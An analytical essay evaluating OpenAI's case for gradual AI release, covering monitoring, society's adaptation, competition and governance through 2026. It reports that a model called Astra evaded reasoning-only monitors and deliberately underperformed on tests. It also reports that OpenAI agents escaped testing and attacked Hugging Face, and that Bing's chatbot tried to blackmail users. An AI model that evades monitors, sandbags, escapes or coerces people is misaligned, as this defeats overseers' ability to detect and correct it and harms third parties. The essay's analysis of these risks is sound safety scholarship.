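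When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, it often got past monitors that read only its reasoning. Astra could also deliberately do badly on a test, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch this reliably. Monitors that could see Astra's actions were much better at detecting sabotage, and one designed for the particular test caught almost all of it.

OpenAI replied that monitoring is only one of several layers. It described the model's underlying alignment as the main protection, for which there was "no substitute", and monitoring as a source of information and an additional safeguard. It reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. OpenAI said that it would not let monitoring degrade beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model's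 alignment holds in unfamiliar situations.

The reply uses defense in depth as OpenAI intended, with one layer making up for another. But OpenAI needs a way to know that the alignment layer is sound. Mowshowitz's *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) points out that some of the system card's main evidence of alignment comes from reading Astra's reasoning, which had become a less reliable source. When a model writes down less, a monitor also has less to flag. Mowshowitz accepts that this doesn't undermine the tests of what Astra did, although he has other doubts about those tests. In a later revision of the card, OpenAI acknowledged that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable, and that readers should also consider the limits of its monitoring.

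Three days after the launch, Pachocki described chain-of-thought monitoring as OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment holds up in new situations, and said the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing". He thought being able to check alignment techniques was arguably even more important than the techniques themselves. If he is right, much of OpenAI's confidence in its main safeguard, alignment, depends on monitoring.

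Mowshowitz also questioned a more reassuring finding. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside innocent text, and inferred that the risk was largely limited to harmful tasks that need no written reasoning. Mowshowitz compared the model to a revolutionary who can still write down train times in a notebook that the secret police read. A model could likewise work through the harmless parts of a bad plan in full view of its monitors.

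Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gave reasons to expect the decline to continue. It found that better initial training on large amounts of data improves what a model can do without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and AI-generated training data can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI's researchers call these abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. On this evidence, reading the chain of thought is not one of the "methods that scale" that OpenAI said in 2025 it was looking for.

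The architecture of future models may make this worse. Astra makes some use of looped processing, in which a model passes information through the same parts of its network repeatedly, allowing it to do more thinking before it writes a word. OpenAI doesn't think looped processing caused the decline. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that several safety experts were more worried about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

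OpenAI is working on replacements, including monitors that examine a model's internal activity. These monitors could be valuable because they don't depend on what the model writes. Until the replacements are shown to work, the company has less protection than it had in the spring.

### Misuse by people and misalignment in the model

Defense in depth works better against people who misuse a model than against a capable model that is itself misaligned. Someone who wants help with a phishing campaign has to word the request so that the model complies, get the answer past a separate classifier, keep their account from attracting attention, and avoid being noticed when the emails go out. These tasks call for different skills, and OpenAI can close the account if the person fails at any of them. Mowshowitz exempts misuse from his objection, since he thinks a developer can often fail early there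 and recover later.

A single cause can also lead to many cases of misuse. Someone who works out how to get past a model's refusals can share the method with thousands of others. Theft of a model's weights would defeat nearly every layer at once, because OpenAI would lose control of the model, as it does when it publishes weights. Information security therefore matters more than its place at the end of OpenAI's 2025 list suggests.

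A misaligned model is an adversary that OpenAI itself trains, tests and monitors. It is present at every layer of defense, and one ability, understanding what its overseers are looking for, helps it at most of them. Protections against misuse can improve in the same release that weakens a protection against misalignment, as happened with Astra. It resisted hidden instructions in web pages and documents in 99.79 per cent of OpenAI's attacks, up from 96.23 per cent for an earlier model, and it was also harder for users to talk into breaking its rules.

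Pachocki expects the line between misuse and a model acting badly on its own to blur, because a very capable agent trained to do harm may go well beyond what the person who trained it intended. Such a case could begin with a human attacker, against whom the layers of defense are fairly independent, and continue with an AI that can get past several of them by itself.

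## Gradual adaptation by society

Some failures will get past any developer's safeguards, and the harm they cause depends partly on how well people outside the company have prepared. OpenAI argues that gradual release gives those people time to prepare (premise 4).

### What co-evolution means

OpenAI often calls this process co-evolution, a term it has never defined. In biology, two species coevolve when each changes in response to the other, as when a plant develops a poison and the insects that eat the plant develop resistance. By analogy, people change their habits, laws and work because of AI, and developers change AI because of how people respond.

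Developers can do their part of the adapting quickly. OpenAI launched Sora 2, a model and app for making videos, on 30 September 2025. Three days later, Altman (2025) wrote on his blog that copyright holders would get finer control over how users could generate their characters, including the power to forbid it. He wrote that with a product out, OpenAI could "do more than just theorize". But OpenAI made this promise to copyright holders only after people had begun making the videos.

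Society's half is harder to observe. It helps to divide it into four parts, with a rough test for each:

- Public understanding: people know roughly what current systems can do and where they fail.
- Law: rules take effect while they still fit the systems they govern.
- Jobs: workers and employers adjust without large numbers of people losing their livelihoods.
- Defenses: likely targets protect themselves before attackers can use a new capability.

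OpenAI's 2023 statement mentioned understanding, regulation and the economy. Defenses became prominent in its proposals of November 2025.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation more strictly, as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. This excludes anything a developer does to change the model or limit who gets it. The paper describes three ways to adapt, using the example of a criminal who writes phishing emails with AI. The targeted company can do all three without the cooperation of an AI company. It can avoid the attack by making its staff's contact details harder to find, defend against it by training staff to recognise such emails, or limit the damage if it succeeds, for example by planting false documents among the real ones beforehand.

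### Altman's confidence and his doubts

In *Reflections* (January 2025), Altman argued that gradual release is the best way to make AI safe, partly because it gives society time to adapt. A month later, he wrote that OpenAI launches products "early and often" partly for this reason.

Sam Altman's most optimistic account is *The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025. He wrote that the takeoff had started but that living through it would probably feel "impressive but manageable". He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expected the world to grow richer so quickly that it could seriously consider policies that had never been possible before. His evidence that people would cope was mostly that they had already adapted to earlier advances. For example, they had been amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph, and soon they were wondering when it would write a novel.

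This shows that people get used to AI, which is a fairly weak form of adaptation. Someone who is no longer surprised that software can imitate a voice may still send money to a caller who sounds like their daughter. Altman's historical example, the change in jobs after the industrial revolution, took generations, so it supports the claim that people adapt eventually but is little evidence of whether they can do it in a few years. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz replied that Altman's essay was an attempt to convince readers that everything would be fine when, by default, it would not be. That is a little harsh, since Altman named solving the alignment problem as the first step, but he does take society's ability to adapt almost for granted.

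Altman has been less confident elsewhere. In Stanford eCorner's *The Subtle Dangers of AGI* (2024), he said he worried about how quickly society could adapt to something so new, and whether it would have enough time to work out a new social contract. Fortune (2025) quoted him in August calling society "quite resilient", but by December he told the television host Jimmy Fallon that he worried about the rate of change (Fore, 2025, *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried*). According to Fortune (2026), he expected the next few years to be "a painful adjustment", although he was not pessimistic about jobs in the long term. These statements are consistent if he thinks society will suffer for a while and then recover, but gradual release is supposed to reduce that suffering.

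### The resilience ecosystem

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, published on 6 November 2025, proposed an "AI resilience ecosystem" modelled on cybersecurity. A whole field made the internet safe to use, rather than a single policy or company. Its encryption protocols, standards, monitoring systems and emergency response teams reduced the risk to a level that people could live with. OpenAI wanted something similar for AI and thought that national governments should encourage it through industrial policy. It did not say who would fund the ecosystem, what the ecosystem should be able to do, or by when.

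The post describes two possible futures. In one, AI resembles earlier technologies, society has a chance to adapt, and conventional policy should work. In the other, superintelligence develops and spreads faster than anything before it. OpenAI wrote that society might then struggle to adapt in the "normal way", that typical regulation probably could not do much either, and that the company would instead need to work closely with the executive branches of several governments.

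OpenAI called the ecosystem essential in both futures. But it doubts that ordinary adaptation would keep up in the second, so it would have little reason to rely on premise 4 there. Altman had written five months earlier that the takeoff had begun.

The cybersecurity ecosystem that OpenAI admires grew largely in response to attacks. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton who also use the cybersecurity analogy and favour resilience, describe some of them in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They recall that early internet attacks completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, and that 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. Repeating that history with AI would be acceptable only if the early attacks were about as harmful as a shopping site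 going offline.

### Outside support for gradual adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known proponents of the view that AI is a "normal technology", which people should treat like electricity or other powerful general-purpose technologies. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argued in 2025 that benefits and harms come when people deploy AI. Before a new capability has these effects, developers must turn models into products, users must learn them, and organisations must change their procedures, sometimes after a change in the law. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks. In a set of slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan estimated that AI's transformative effects would unfold "over decades".

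If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society has a good deal of time to adapt. But most of that time comes from how slowly hospitals, courts and companies take up new technology, and would exist whatever OpenAI's release policy was. If OpenAI had kept its models secret for two years and then released the latest one, a hospital would still have needed years to buy it, test it, train its staff and settle who was liable for its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore support the conclusion that society can adapt gradually, but their view makes gradual release less important to that adaptation.

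They also point out that their argument about slow effects doesn't apply to attackers. A criminal can use a new model the day it is released, without going through a procurement process. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their work, objects that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, and that a gradual start would not make AI continuous with past technologies.

Bernardi and colleagues give a different reason to rely on adaptation. They argue that controls on developers will become less effective. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, by one estimate, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more people become able to build a given system, one company's caution matters less. They recommend releasing frontier systems in stages to give society more time to adapt.

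They also explain that society must use the time to identify the risks, choose responses, carry them out, check whether they work, and then start again. They call the capacity to keep doing this "resilience." They warn that AI may create problems faster than society can solve them, especially where early damage is hard to reverse. For example, if automation caused mass unemployment and political unrest, it would be harder to restore order than it would have been to help workers at the start.

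### Evidence on adaptation so far

Use of AI has spread extremely quickly, but understanding of it has lagged behind. Altman wrote in *Reflections* that ChatGPT had grown from about 100 million weekly users to more than 300 million, and by April 2025 it had 500 million. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that hardly anyone was using models that reason in writing nearly a year after they first appeared. Their use rose sharply only when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search, and called the gap between how people used AI and what it could do "immense".

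By OpenAI's own account, after three years of releases most people had adapted to a much weaker technology than the one available, which is awkward for its argument that gradual release helps society adapt. People did learn some things from experience that nobody had predicted, and Narayanan and Kapoor include among these the harmful effects of flattering chatbots and AI companions. They also note that the election manipulation many people had expected did not happen. Gradual release seems to be better at correcting people's fears about current AI than at preparing them for the systems that will follow within a year.

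Using AI in a business takes more work than using a chatbot at home. Narayanan and Kapoor report that OpenAI engineers work with customers such as John Deere, which makes farm machinery, and directly with farmers, on uses such as personalised advice about pesticides. If firms need that much help, many will adopt AI slowly. That gives their workers time to adjust, but it also leaves the firms with little of the experience that gradual release is supposed to provide.

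The overall figures on jobs are fairly reassuring. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who observed that American unemployment was below 5 per cent and that employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely* reports that Altman considered a broad collapse unlikely in 2026, though he expected most customer support jobs to disappear.

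Overall employment figures can hide trouble for people starting their careers. In August 2025, according to Fortune, Altman acknowledged predictions that AI would replace half of entry-level white-collar workers in as little as five years, but he expected young people to adapt better than others. Even graduates who are excellent at using AI may not find work if firms stop advertising entry-level jobs. Hiring few beginners now would also leave firms with fewer experienced people in ten years.

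Defenses had one severe test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did, but gradual release had given it no warning, because OpenAI had never released the model that most of the agents ran on.

Few targets are as well prepared as Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended, and call the American government's efforts to build resilience "underwhelming". But they offer one strong argument for wide release. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. These became some of defenders' main tools, helped by the fact that defenders know their own systems better than attackers do. AI may follow the same pattern where defenders have the staff to use it. A small hospital may not, and an attacker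 needs only one unfixed flaw.

### When the rule arrives after the system

Law has the clearest delays of any part of society's adaptation. Suppose a government sees what a new AI system can do and takes a year to write a rule and put it into effect. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, then by the time the rule takes effect, AI can complete tasks eight times as long. If it doubles every seven months, closer to the average pace that METR measured from 2019, the increase is a little over threefold. In general, task length grows by a factor of 2^(delay / doubling time).

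| Delay before the rule applies | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months | 23 times | 5.9 times |
| 40 months | 1,024 times | 52 times |

Actual delays are often longer than a year. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, in June 2025. It takes effect about 18 months later, on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were originally due to apply from August 2026. The EU has moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).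 The earlier date is 40 months after the Act entered into force. The 1,024 in the table is not a forecast, since the trend may not last, but even the slower pace gives a factor of about 50.

Some rules go out of date more slowly. A duty to tell job applicants that software has screened them makes as much sense for a strong system as for a weak one. Rules that depend on what AI cannot do are more likely to become outdated. For example, a rule that lets software handle a routine task because a person will check every result may fail once the software produces a thousand results an hour.

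Gradual release helps lawmakers understand a new system if it is similar to one they have already watched for a year. But they usually learn what the newest system can do when the public does. Bernardi and colleagues describe information that could give them earlier warning, including reports of large training runs and of dangerous capabilities found in tests before release. A year's notice from developers would offset a year's delay in making rules, without changing the pace of release.

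OpenAI has been inconsistent about whether governments should use the time it says gradual release gives them. In 2023 it listed the chance to put regulation in place as a benefit of gradual release. In November 2025 it argued that most uses of current AI should face minimal additional regulation and "certainly" not a patchwork of rules from 50 states. Congress had passed no general AI law to replace state rules, so under that policy governments would have left most of the available time unused, though OpenAI may be right that 50 sets of rules would be a poor way to regulate AI. A year later, OpenAI was proposing mandatory safeguards for developers whose systems pass certain capability thresholds.

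### Releasing and then waiting

Replying to OpenAI's 2023 statement in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten argued that if OpenAI really wanted society to adjust to each system, it would release one, wait until society had fully adapted and alignment researchers had learned all they could from it, and only then release the next. Instead, OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and was planning to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander thought nobody believed society had even partially adapted to any of them. In his view, OpenAI was gradualist only in the sense that it wasn't doing lots of research in secret and then releasing it all at once.

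He is right that nothing in OpenAI's statements makes the next release depend on how society has coped with the last one. OpenAI has thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but none for how well society has adapted. It could wait three months or three years between releases and describe either as giving society time.

"Fully adapted" is too strict a condition, though. Societies have not fully adapted to social media, or arguably to cars, and a developer that waited for full adaptation would never release a second system. It would also be hard to tell when a society had fully adapted. People might seem well adapted because they had handed their important decisions over to AI, which is one of the dangers Bernardi and colleagues describe.

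A narrower condition would be easier to defend. A developer could first give a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws to hospitals and power companies, and release it widely only after most of them had used it to repair their systems. The developer could check whether they had done so, and the wait would have an end. But waiting would achieve little if a rival released a similar model in the meantime. Alexander's larger complaint was about the race that OpenAI had helped start.

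OpenAI accepted part of the principle in 2023, writing that slowing down at critical points might be important to give society enough time to adapt, even if there were no technical need to. That is close to Alexander's schedule, but OpenAI applied this only to AI that can speed up its own development, while Alexander wanted the waiting to start with chatbots.

### The public as test subject

Hamza Chaudhry, who works on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to humanity, told Nolan in 2025 that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". He said no other industry would be allowed to do this, and he worried that gradual rollouts could expose people to harmful capabilities before anyone had fully dealt with them.

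The claim about other industries is too sweeping, because software companies routinely test changes on their users and regulators do not approve most consumer products before they go on sale. The comparison with medicine is a stronger objection. Drug companies also give a new product to a few people first and to more people later, much as in a staged release. But the volunteers have agreed to take part, a regulator decides whether the drug can go on sale, and the researchers must say beforehand what they are measuring. The people who got the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 had agreed only to use ChatGPT, and OpenAI was not measuring how flattering the model was.

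OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, but it has argued publicly that the alternative would be worse. If developers worked in secret and then released a very powerful system, everyone would become a test subject at once, with no experience to help them and much more at stake. This is a good argument against sudden release, but it doesn't address consent or who should decide that a system is ready. Chaudhry's objection also doesn't require secrecy, since a company could publish what it is building and how its tests are going while fewer people use the product.

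Altman has shown that OpenAI can make its experiments more like proper trials. When Sora 2 launched, he promised periodic checks on users' mood and wellbeing. He also said that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that the app had made their lives better. If they did not, OpenAI would make significant changes, and it would withdraw the app if those failed. Sora 2 therefore had a stated outcome and a stopping rule, which the GPT-4o update lacked. But OpenAI would still collect the evidence and judge the result itself, and the standard covers only users, not people whose faces appear in someone else's fake videos.

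## Competition and the speed of progress

A release can teach its developer a lot and give the public some practice with the technology, but still make the world less safe if it leads other developers to rush. Premise 6 of OpenAI's argument is that deployment does not add more danger than the learning from it removes. OpenAI conceded in 2023 that an unsafe race might one day make this premise false, but it did not explain how anyone would know if that had happened.

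### How a release speeds up the field

A company's successful launch persuades investors that AI can make money, and they fund both the company and its competitors. Rivals that had been holding back a model now have a reason to launch it, because they lose customers by waiting.

Rivals can also copy a public model. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. When OpenAI released o1-preview, it hid the model's chain of thought from users, and Pachocki gives preventing distillation as a secondary reason. (The main one was to protect the reasoning from pressure that would make it less useful for monitoring.)

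Mowshowitz argues that a company that gets everyone into the habit of releasing models as soon as they are ready also affects other companies' decisions. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

ChatGPT, launched on 30 November 2022, is the main case. Other companies moved quickly in the months that followed:

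| 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 January | Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI |
| 6 February | Google announced its chatbot, Bard |
| 7 February | Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine, using an OpenAI model |
| 24 February | Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers |
| 14 March | OpenAI released GPT-4, and Anthropic released its chatbot, Claude |
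| 16 March | The Chinese company Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot |

These companies must already have had most of the technology, because fifteen weeks is too short to build a large language model from nothing. Anthropic said in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, and that it was releasing Claude now that the gap with the best public models had narrowed. ChatGPT therefore probably had more effect on when rivals launched their products than on what they could build.

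ChatGPT's effect on spending was probably larger and lasted longer. Mowshowitz calls it a "starting gun" for a massive increase in interest in, use of and spending on large language models. He says it also brought OpenAI a great deal of money and attention and helped turn OpenAI into a product company. Another chatbot might have had the same effect a year later, so it would be unfair to blame OpenAI for everything that followed.

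Mowshowitz also points out that the launch's main effects had little to do with whether progress is continuous or sudden, the question OpenAI thought had shaped people's views of the launch. Investment speeds up the field whether capability grows smoothly or in jumps, so OpenAI's claim that deployment aids safety in a continuous world doesn't address the concern of people who mainly worry about the race.

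### What lost time costs

In a 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander described moving fast as "burning timeline", meaning that it uses up the years left before AI becomes dangerous. A year earlier, forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected superintelligence around 2043. By the time he wrote, they expected it in 2031, though he thought they had probably overreacted. On those dates, alignment researchers had eight years left instead of twenty, and would have to work two and a half times as fast to finish the same work.

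Losing a year matters more when fewer years are left. If dangerous AI is twenty years away and a release brings it forward by one year, researchers have to learn enough from the release to become about 5 per cent more productive to compensate. The required gain rises to 14 per cent if dangerous AI is eight years away, and to 50 per cent if it is three years away. A release that was worth the lost time in 2020 might not be worth it now, even if researchers learned just as much from it.

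This calculation assumes that the amount of work and the number of researchers stay the same, but ChatGPT may have drawn more people into safety research. OpenAI also argues that stronger models make that research more productive. Pachocki's examples are reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was key to training early AI assistants, and chain-of-thought monitoring, which became possible only with reasoning models. But like OpenAI's earlier examples, both depended mainly on building stronger models rather than releasing them.

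### Three arguments for moving fast

Alexander suggested three arguments for why a company that cared about safety might still hurry. He based them on debates he had heard and had not asked OpenAI.

The first argument is that a careful developer should save its lead for later. Suppose the most careful developer is two years ahead of its less careful rivals. It can slow down at any time until they catch up. If it slows down now, alignment researchers get two more years to study chatbots that sometimes give rude answers. If it waits until just before dangerous systems arrive, they get two more years to study models that might invent weapons. That time is much more valuable, so the developer should go as fast as it can today.

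This works only if the developer can get and keep a lead, and Alexander doubted that anyone could. DeepMind, now part of Google, thought it was establishing a lead, but OpenAI caught up. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months, and small startups soon matched its image generator, DALL-E. In his view, the research had "just moved everyone forward together".

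OpenAI slowed down in August 2026, but only by weeks. It paused reinforcement learning on its newest deployment models for two weeks, and on 7 August it moved GPT-6 Astra into more secure environments because of preliminary evidence about the model's hacking ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that in the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while other models received 17.2 per cent more, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power measured, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. The restrictions held back the riskiest model, as OpenAI intended, but hardly slowed the company as a whole.

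Alexander's compute argument concerns the compute overhang that OpenAI also mentioned in 2023. He imagines an AI with an IQ of 200, which people could probably handle and learn from, and another with an IQ of 1,000, which they might not be able to handle. Researchers would want as much time as possible between the two. If companies do a lot of research now, they will find most of the easy algorithmic improvements, and progress will then depend on building bigger computers, which is slow and hard to hide. If they wait, the first AI might find those improvements itself and quickly reach an IQ of 1,000.

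For this to work, developers have to run out of easy algorithmic improvements before dangerous systems arrive, and computing power has to grow slowly. Neither seems likely at the moment. Pachocki writes that meaningful progress in algorithms tends to go along with access to computing power, so more hardware may keep leading to new ideas. In his April 2026 principles, Altman said that OpenAI was "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small". Releasing a popular product helps pay for more hardware, which works against the slow growth in computing power that the argument depends on.

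The fire alarm argument is that it would be better for something frightening to happen early. Alexander's example of a warning that failed was Bing's chatbot, which tried to blackmail users in 2023 and mostly made people laugh. A stronger AI might one day kill a few people. Governments and companies would then take the danger seriously, and they could do more about it with five years' warning than with five months'.

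The argument requires people to respond sensibly to the alarm, and Alexander thought governments might ignore it or make things worse. Two events in 2026 partly tested this. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and in July, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the Mythos announcement pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. The Hugging Face disclosure came a week before a large group of AI researchers asked for help making a slowdown possible.

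People respond to alarms, at least to some extent. But neither alarm came from a public release, so they are evidence for building and testing models early and telling the public what happened, but not for selling the models.

All three arguments also assume that gaining a little time later justifies losing a lot of time now. Alignment researchers told Alexander that they already had enough work with existing models and would prefer to understand those before the next generation arrived. One said that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. Companies would also have to use their lead for safety just when it was most profitable to use it for something else.

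### The commercial motive

A company that sells AI has a financial reason to release it, whatever it believes about safety, but this doesn't make OpenAI's argument false. Pachocki writes that around 2017, OpenAI concluded that it could stay at the frontier and influence what AGI does to the world only by getting far more computing power than it had planned for. Selling to customers is a more respectable way to pay for that computing power than many others. A developer that cannot afford to train leading models will learn little about their dangers and have little influence over its rivals.

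Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI's iterative deployment, like everyone else's, is "primarily a business case". He thinks the safety case supports the same policy for now, but essentially by coincidence. If he is right, OpenAI's releases so far are little evidence of what it would do if safety and profit conflicted.

There is some evidence of how OpenAI acts when safety conflicts with speed. In April 2025, it launched the flattering version of GPT-4o because users liked it, although some of its expert testers had doubts. But Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has pressed OpenAI to keep its charitable commitments, found this encouraging but pointed out that the public doesn't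 know when or why the committee asked. The August pause also set OpenAI back, although it came after the company's agents had attacked somebody else.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, was much harsher about the March 2025 post. He told Nolan that it felt like "marketing", a way to hype AGI and an excuse to "dump stuff in the real world" without first sandboxing it properly. His claim about OpenAI's motives is difficult to prove, and a company can sincerely believe a convenient idea. His criticism of the sandboxing seems stronger after the Hugging Face attack, but the agents escaped during testing, so in that case OpenAI needed a better sandbox whether or not it planned a release.

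Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever led the company's Superalignment team, which worked on the long-term risks of superintelligence. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that over the preceding years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power, but about six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the company never delivered it. These sources are anonymous, but they were in a position to know whether OpenAI kept the promise, and their account fits what Leike said publicly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who once focused on long-term risks had left.

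The broken promise matters for premise 6 because a developer has to act on what it learns from releasing a model. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to increase. Computing power is one of the few parts of that ratio that anyone can measure. If a company learns from a release but puts most of its resources into the next model, the release will speed up capability progress more reliably than it improves safety.

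OpenAI now spends more on at least one kind of safety. The Next Web reports that safety monitoring adds 20 per cent to the company's use of computing power. The figure happens to match the Superalignment team's, but monitoring helps to catch today's models misbehaving, whereas that team was meant to work out how to control much stronger ones.

### What became of the 2023 promises

In its 2023 statement, OpenAI responded to worries about profit by saying it had tried to structure itself so that its incentives aligned with a good outcome. It named three safeguards.

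| Safeguard in 2023 | Intended effect | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on investors' returns | Less reason to risk a catastrophe for unlimited profit | Gone since October 2025 |
| Control by a nonprofit | Power to override any for-profit interest | Narrower, and strongest on safety and security |
| The Charter's clause on assisting a rival | No race in the last stage before AGI | Still in the Charter, but hard to enforce |

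OpenAI removed its profit cap when it completed its restructuring. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft received a 27 per cent stake worth about $135 billion. The nonprofit, which had been entitled to all profits above the cap, received 26 per cent and the right to more shares if the company's shares rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warned that this might lead the nonprofit to favour speed when the public needed caution. Tenfold growth in 15 years is about 17 per cent a year, an ambitious target for a company already worth about $500 billion.

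The loss of the profit cap is easy to exaggerate. OpenAI had capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, so the limit could hardly have affected a decision to launch a chatbot. It would have mattered most if the company had been close to enormous profits and tempted to take a terrible risk to get them, a situation OpenAI had mentioned in 2023.

The nonprofit kept more of its power than OpenAI had first proposed, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on it. The new company's directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders, when they decide on safety and security. The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, although shareholders can also remove up to a third of them in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote.

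These formal powers are considerable, and Paul Christiano's membership adds a good deal of expertise, but the committee can only stop what it knows about. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported that Kolter was still the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board, and that it had found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members all work part-time, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they heard about the agents' escapes in May and June before the attack in July.

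Of the three promises, only the Charter clause deals directly with racing. OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Alexander called this a great start but asked who would decide what counted as AGI, which projects were value-aligned and when the odds had passed one half. OpenAI has not answered these questions, and in a close race every company will be tempted to think that its rivals don't qualify.

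Altman's new principles leave out OpenAI's commitment to step aside, but this does not repeal it, since the attorneys general had required the new company to adopt the whole Charter as the principles it would use to carry out its mission. Euronews (2026) therefore slightly overstated the change when it reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside. However, the commitment is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, which would have made it legally binding. Altman's principles instead include a looser expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work", which it could do while still competing with them.

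### The 2026 calls for a slower pace

In the summer of 2026, leading AI developers began to say publicly that the field might need to slow down. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first of them to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Three weeks earlier, it had written in *2028* (2026) that it was essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China in AI. The two positions are hard to combine unless China joins the pause.

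Four days after Anthropic's call, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, proposed an international organisation that could slow development when necessary. They wrote that the incentives of commercial and national competition were "hard to escape". They also named an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language.

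The signatories blamed "intense competitive pressure" for the fact that no company could afford to slow down alone. Axios described this as a prisoner's dilemma. An example with invented numbers shows what that means, with each number standing for how good the outcome is for one company:

| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 8 | 1 |
| The company races | 10 | 4 |

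The company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Its rival reasons the same way, so both race and each gets a payoff of 4, although each could have had 8 if neither had raced. Only an outside authority or a binding agreement can solve the problem.

But the numbers change if the company believes that racing ahead might end in disaster for everyone, including itself. Suppose that racing against a slower rival is worth only 7. The company would then rather slow down if its rival does too. With these numbers, it should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 75 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. Nobody has to force it, as long as it has a reliable way to check whether its rival is slowing down. This seems closer to the situation the signatories described, and it explains why they wanted tools first.

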